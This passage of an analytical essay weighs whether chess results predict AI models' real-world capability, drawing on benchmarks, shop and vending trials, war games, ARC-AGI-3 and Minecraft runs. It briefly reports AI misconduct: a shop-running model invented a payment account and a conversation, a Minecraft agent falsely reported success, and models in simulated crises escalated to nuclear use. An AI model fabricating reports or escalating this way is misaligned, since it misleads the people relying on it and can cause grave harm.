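The reply is that a proxy is useful only where direct tests are expensive or impossible, and that command has closer substitutes than chess. When Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena, Kelly wrote, "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." Poker players can't see each other's cards, and some Werewolf players lie about who they are.

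*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) uses StarCraft, a computer game in which two sides gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing most of what the other is doing. Each model gets an hour to write a program that plays the game and to try it in practice games. The program then plays against programs written by people. Each model does this five times, and the cost varies widely between models. GPT-6 Astra won, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of the cost per run. The benchmark tests a model's ability to program a StarCraft player more than its ability to play the game itself, but it does include hidden information, scarce resources and an enemy.

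An army can also test a model on parts of the real work. It can have the model draft supply plans while human planners keep making the decisions, and later compare the drafts with what happened. A factory can do the same with production schedules, or run the model on last year's orders. These trials take staff time but put almost nothing at risk. They don't test a model under attack, and the critics are right that no safe direct test of that exists.

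### A worked decision

Whether a cheap test is worth using depends on how often it leads to a better decision. All the figures in this example are invented. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is capable of a job. Deploying it gains $30,000 if it is capable and loses $50,000 if it isn't. Without any test, deployment has an expected value of

0.5 × $30,000 − 0.5 × $50,000 = −$10,000,

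so the company would not deploy the model. It would have to be at least 62.5% sure to break even.

Suppose again that 60% of capable models and 95% of incapable ones fail at chess, so 40% and 5% pass. If the company deploys the model only after a pass, the chess test is worth

0.5 × 0.40 × $30,000 − 0.5 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $4,750

before its cost. A direct trial that gives the right answer 90% of the time, for capable and incapable models alike, is worth

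0.5 × 0.90 × $30,000 − 0.5 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $11,000.

A company that can run only one of them should therefore choose the direct trial unless it costs over $6,250 more than the chess test. The chess test is worth less because it rejects 60% of the capable models, which costs the company an average of $9,000 in missed gains, compared with $1,500 for the trial. This outweighs the benefit of letting through fewer incapable models than the trial does.

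A chess failure wouldn't change the company's decision here, because it lowers the estimate from 50% to 39% and the company already wasn't going to deploy the model at 50%. The whole $4,750 comes from passes, which raise the estimate to 89%. The critics rely entirely on failures, which would change the decision only if the company had started out fairly confident in the model.

| Estimate before the test | Without a test | After a chess failure | After a chess pass |
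|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Don't deploy | Don't deploy | Don't deploy |
| 17% to 62.5% | Don't deploy | Don't deploy | Deploy |
| 62.5% to 72.5% | Deploy | Don't deploy | Deploy |
| Above 72.5% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

The company can also use the tests in sequence, deploying any model that passes the chess test and giving the direct trial only to models that fail it. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, this plan is worth $10,475 before costs, and 22.5% of models skip the trial. With a $250 chess test and a $5,000 trial, it leaves $6,350, compared with $6,000 for the trial alone and $4,500 for chess alone. On these numbers, failing at chess is a reason to give a model the direct trial, whereas the critics would reject the model.

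The result changes when the stakes are higher. Suppose deploying an incapable model loses 20 times what deploying a capable one gains, as it easily might in war. The user then has to be more than 95% sure that the model is capable before deploying it. For a user who starts at 50%, a chess pass isn't nearly enough, and a failure would change the decision only for someone who starts between about 95% and 97%. But if only 10% of capable models failed at chess, as the critics seem to assume, a failure would stop anyone who starts below 99.5%. So even in war, how much a failure should count depends on how often capable models fail at chess, however cheap the test is.

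### What cheap grading does to training

Grading matters to developers as well as testers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This takes a huge number of scores, so it works best on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests.

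Chess suits training on graded examples very well because an engine can do the grading. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on about 15 billion engine evaluations. A chess master working without a break, at one minute per evaluation, would need about 28,500 years to produce them. Nobody could collect that many grades for battle plans or ways of running a factory.

*ChessBench* counts poor chess as evidence against the models because a lasting world model should have been easiest to acquire in chess. But few customers pay for a language model's chess, so a weak score may show only that the developer didn't try to improve it. The small model in *ChessArena* gave mostly legal moves after researchers trained it, so its original score was a poor guide to what it could learn.

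Lack of effort only partly explains the failure at chess, however. The Princeton researchers tried to make a small language model good at chess, but most of the strength of their system, Queen, came from a chess engine's network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that this network has a rating of 2987 by itself, 290 points above Queen. The version without the network lost all 32 of its games, although it had also had a lot of chess training.

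### Whether developers train on chess

The clearest evidence comes from an appendix to the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which states that GPT-4's initial training data included records of chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. This confirms, for one model, the critics' premise that language models have read a lot of chess. GPT-4 still played badly, so reading good games wasn't enough to make it play well. The same paper used tens of thousands of chess puzzles to study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but that research doesn't show that OpenAI gave its products chess practice.

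*OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* gives indirect evidence of how much chess was in the training data of two older OpenAI models. A model that writes without a prompt produces text that roughly resembles its training data. About 4% of the documents davinci-002 produced this way were chess games, as were 1% of those from the smaller babbage-002. Game records are short, so the post estimates that chess made up perhaps 1% of the text, or less. It also says the games may have come from a later stage of training that included more chess.

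After xAI's Grok 4 reached the final of the Game Arena exhibition in August 2025, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "xAI spent almost no effort on chess" and called the model's ability a "side effect", according to The Independent. He had an interest in saying so, since it made a good result look more impressive and excused any defeat. If he was right, a model can do well against its rivals without special training, though those rivals may not have had any either.

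There seems to be no public evidence on whether the leading models of 2026 were trained specifically to play chess. Google has a motive to train for the game, since it helped set up Game Arena and its models play the best chess, but that doesn't show that it did. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the difference between two models' chess reflects general ability and how much reflects chess training.

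This uncertainty also makes a pass less useful. If chess training let 30% of incapable models pass, as in the earlier example, a model that passed would have a 57% chance of being capable, short of the 62.5% the company needs. The test would then be worth nothing, even if it were free. In this example, it loses all its value once 24% of incapable models can pass.

Developers can also train models for direct tests, especially public ones, so a company is better off using tasks from its own files that no developer has seen. But training for a software test at least gives a model practice in writing software.

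## How models do at the work the argument says they must fail

In August 2025 Kreinin used language models' failures at chess to make a testable prediction about software, that the models would never manage large code bases on their own. His own trials had gone badly. When he asked Cursor, a coding tool that runs on language models, to rewrite calls of the form f(obj) and g(obj) as obj.f() and obj.g(), it occasionally mixed up f and g. This is the same kind of small lapse as trying to move a knight from a square it has already left.

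### Software

The newest direct evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

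Monitoring a training run mostly means reading numbers as they arrive and reporting trouble. Serving code has to fit into an existing system, where a change in one place can slow or break another. Kreinin would expect models to do worse on serving code. He wouldn't expect them to succeed a quarter of the time, because he meant his "never" literally. His defenders can answer that finishing a task inside a code base is a much smaller job than managing the code base, and that researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably leave out the ones they think are hopeless.

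METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours. In January, Cotra had forecast about 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

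METR published that update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. The version of the task set that METR introduced in January had 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 hours, just above Opus 4.5's estimate, to 66 hours, more than a full work week.

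A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The models of 2026 have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, where gains are harder.

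A 50% horizon is also a long way from reliability. METR's standard method assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of task length grows. For a model with horizon *H*, the chance of finishing a task that takes a person *t* hours is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose *H* is 40 hours and, for illustration, *b* is 1. The model finishes 40-hour tasks half the time and 10-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

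Models have much shorter horizons on work inside companies than on METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR horizons. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's 46% success rate also implies roughly even odds of success on tasks of about three hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

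METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests a reason for such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with an existing code base. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Kreinin similarly complains that models lack a picture of the program, but a new hire lacks one too, and that doesn't make them incapable of the job. A model's ability to do the job depends on whether it can build that picture as it works or find it in the files.

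### Large code bases

The evidence from 2025 supported Kreinin's argument. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR had 16 programmers carry out 246 tasks in familiar projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. However, the trial tested people using AI assistants rather than agents working alone, and its models are now far out of date.

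*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software. Their reasons were poor code quality and broken conventions. The broken conventions would support Kreinin if the model hadn't taken in the rest of the project's code, but not if it broke them because nobody scored it on them during training.

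The strongest evidence against the argument is a program that agents wrote and maintained themselves. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the project. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini wrote the tests and the surrounding system but let the agents choose what to do next. Toward the end, new features and fixes often broke working code, evidently because the program had grown too large for the agents to change safely.

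As a claim about what is impossible, Kreinin's prediction has failed on most readings. Agents have managed a code base that many programmers would call large, though not one with the millions of lines that big companies maintain. The prediction is more useful as advice to employers, because an agent that succeeds at serving code one time in four isn't autonomous if a person has to check every attempt.

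Kreinin expected outsiders to know enough about such systems to settle whether they still count as language models, but outsiders know less about the newest systems than he assumed.

### Work that no program can mark

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, in one task models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

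Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. OpenAI had advertised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work when it launched the first GPT-6 Astra in September. That claim could be consistent with Epoch's result, because a model can have better judgement than every other model and still fall short of the people who already do the job.

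If these failures have a counterpart in chess, it is the legal but weak move of a player who has misjudged the position. They don't look much like illegal moves, because someone who designs a useless test may have kept track of every fact in the brief. The critics rely far more on illegal moves than on weak ones.

### Shops, simulated businesses and production lines

Marcus blamed a missing world model for the losses of a small shop that Claude ran. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It let people talk it into discounts and sold goods below cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it reported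 a conversation about restocking with a person it had made up.

The invented account and conversation are failures to keep track of the facts, which is what the critics warn about. The discounts and the cubes look more like bad business judgment. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better records of stock and customers and had to follow procedures before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare. Because the models and the tools changed together, it is unclear which change helped more.

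In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models repeatedly run a simulated vending machine business, starting each run with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely. In one run, it assumed an order had arrived on its due date when it hadn't. It tried to stock the machine, failed, concluded that the business had collapsed, and eventually wrote to the FBI about the daily fee, which the simulation was still charging.

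This may be the closest business equivalent to a chess model playing as if it had a knight that isn't there. The model had a false record of where something was, and each later step followed from it. A full memory doesn't seem to explain such failures, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model ran out of room for earlier text. The model would have avoided the episode by checking that goods had arrived before using them.

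Later models did better at a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. In results from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into an average of about $5,480 over a simulated year, and Claude Opus 4.5 turned it into about $4,970. At chess, Gemini 3 Pro on high effort rates 1963 on the Lichess scale, while Opus 4.5 solved only 14% of Epoch AI's puzzles. Those chess results come from different tests, but they gave no reason to expect that the two models would run a business about equally well.

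Evidence about production lines is thinner. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tested models in Factorio, a computer game about building automated factories. The models worked out that electric drills would speed up growth, but they couldn't automate the production of complicated goods such as electronic circuits. They were poor at spatial reasoning and at diagnosing errors. This fits the critics' argument better than the vending results do, because factory layout and chess both depend on where things are in space. But the models date from early 2025, when most language models also played chess very badly, and the game leaves out problems that real factories face, such as worn bearings and late deliveries.

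### War games

Published studies of models in military roles mostly test what a model would choose rather than whether it can keep track of a campaign. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of a model played the leaders of eight invented nations, choosing each turn from a list of actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

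Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. A government would want to know this before giving a model any part in a crisis. But the models kept count of the missiles and reasoned at length about what the other side believed and whether its threats were credible before they chose to escalate.

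Comparisons with human players are rarer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with several OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. The models' responses also changed considerably when the scenario was changed.

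A planning study comes closer to what the critics have in mind. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had a language model draft battle plans for a military version of StarCraft II. The model produced workable plans in seconds and revised them when a human commander commented, but its side took heavier casualties than with some other methods.

These results are little guide to how a model would perform in a real war. The designers decided what each action would lead to, so doing well meant acting in line with their theory of conflict. In the crisis games the opponent was often another model, with similar training and perhaps similar blind spots. No one had to act on a scout's false report or find fuel for a column that had taken the wrong road. A good result wouldn't justify putting a model in command, but a bad one is still informative, because escalating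 for no good reason in a simple game is a reason not to use the model.

### Unfamiliar games with hidden rules

Each environment in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a small turn-based game with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. Members of the public have solved every environment.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for Astra, each from a different harness (the software that passes information between a model and a test). In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

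| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI quotes the 99.9%, which Astra scored with its earlier reasoning intact. In that setup, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting. In the standard setup, where it kept only its notes, it scored less than two-thirds even at maximum effort. Both results are genuine and the network was the same, so much of the shortfall came from losing information between turns. This bears on the argument from chess because a critic who saw only the standard scores could have concluded that Astra couldn't model new situations. The best standard run also cost more, at $26,098 against $18,817 for the 99.9% run.

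Astra also used few actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 people and set its human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. At maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. A player that doesn't understand a game has to try things more or less at random, so this is good evidence that Astra had worked out the rules.

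One of Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's square, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Astra made up this notation as it played, and it does the same job as FEN, the notation people designed for recording chess positions. In a third set-up, where Astra could run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze, for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what then happened, a kind of check the vending-machine model needed.

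In 2025 Marcus wrote that language models never form proper models of anything. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates symbolic world models, which he had urged the field to do for nearly a decade. He says that it does this to an unknown extent and that the key question is how robust the ability is. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and he calls his whole assessment very tentative.

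He presents this as a victory, but it removes a step that the argument from chess needs. That argument treats illegal moves as evidence that a model lacks world models in general, and its best-known defender no longer claims this about Astra. Kreinin had predicted a breakthrough that would give machines a general ability to build models of "novel worlds". Astra's notes may be the start of that breakthrough, or they may show that he underrated the existing approach.

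Marcus also suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended work and would do best where answers can be checked. The November results from METR and Epoch AI fit his suspicion well. ARC Prize similarly notes that the games in its own test have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Video games that last for days

Long runs in commercial games test whether a model can keep following a plan for a day or more. In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished the game after 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571. The game stayed paused while the model reasoned, and the model received screenshots and its own position. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run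 as a benchmark. Portal came out in 2007, so Astra had surely read descriptions of its puzzles.

The testing company Vals AI ran Astra for 141 hours in Minecraft, where the player gathers materials, builds tools and can eventually fight a dragon. Astra got further than any earlier model in this test. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a partly automatic farm for blazes, a kind of monster, and collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls, which a player needs to reach the dragon. It stored them in a chest at its camp, next to the bed where it would return after dying, but a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed.

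Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* quotes the company's log, which shows that Astra discovered the loss only later. Astra then grew potatoes for hours instead of starting again. Its notes included a rule never to leave valuables in an unprotected chest and a reminder that the tall green things ahead were sugar cane, not creepers. Observers saw only a change in the model's behavior, which press reports described as defeat and even trauma.

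Astra's record of its possessions was presumably wrong for a while, but that did little harm by itself. The serious mistakes were keeping everything valuable in one exposed place and then failing to resume the plan, and a player with a perfect record of the world could have made both.

A month later, a team of four agents finished the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how they controlled their characters by writing short programs. They wrote 2,783 of them and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, at a list price of about $520. The researchers gave them no plan or roles, but they could use a standard code library to detect exactly what was around them, even behind solid rock. The agents played on the Easy setting, and the paper covers a single run. Another group had already reported that a single Claude Opus 5 agent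 killed the dragon, though it had access to 37 ready-made Minecraft tools.

The characters died 605 times, about once every three minutes. Checkmate ends a chess game, but a character that dies in Minecraft returns and can sometimes recover what it dropped. When one character drowned while carrying all twelve of the eyes that open the dragon's portal, two agents told a third exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish. The third agent picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

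The agents did lose track of the facts. One burned to death and a second later reported that it was coming back with twelve units of blaze powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Another agent's program falsely reported a success, and the agent withdrew the claim two minutes later. Other mistakes lasted much longer. The team had been in the dragon's territory for nearly eight hours before one agent explained that crystals on nearby towers kept restoring the dragon's health.

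### Chess results beside results at work

For a few models there are both chess results and direct tests of other work.

| Model | Chess | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% of Epoch AI's first set of puzzles | Five-hour software tasks half the time; a profitable simulated business |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal replies in 17% of positions after random moves, without extended reasoning | Twelve-hour software tasks half the time; a 100,000-line compiler |
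| GPT-6 Astra | Rating of 1996; 99.5% of first attempts legal | Week-long tasks; up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; stalled in Minecraft after one explosion |

If capable models almost never failed at chess, it would be surprising for two that did, both Claude models, to come out within three months of each other. They are weaker counterexamples than they look, because both come from a company that works hard on coding, and because Opus 4.6 could reason at length when programming but not in that chess test. Still, anyone who rejected them for their chess would have passed over two of the best coding models available at the time.

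Astra is better than both models at chess and at long tasks, as one would expect if newer models improve at everything. Among models of the same generation, chess is less useful for predicting performance on other tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on Epoch AI's software index and Astra 164, although Astra leads overall by 166 to 164. Fable 5.1 has no chess rating on high effort, so the closest comparison is with Fable 5.2. Its rating is too close to Astra's to tell which is better at chess.

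These cases support the part of the critics' warning that concerns false records. The vending machine's missing order, the shop's invented account and the blaze powder that a dead character was supposedly still carrying are all the kind of error that chess exposes. Each appeared in a message that sounded normal. The agents in Minecraft caught theirs within minutes because the game had announced the death to everyone. A business that wants the same protection needs an alert for when a delivery hasn't come.
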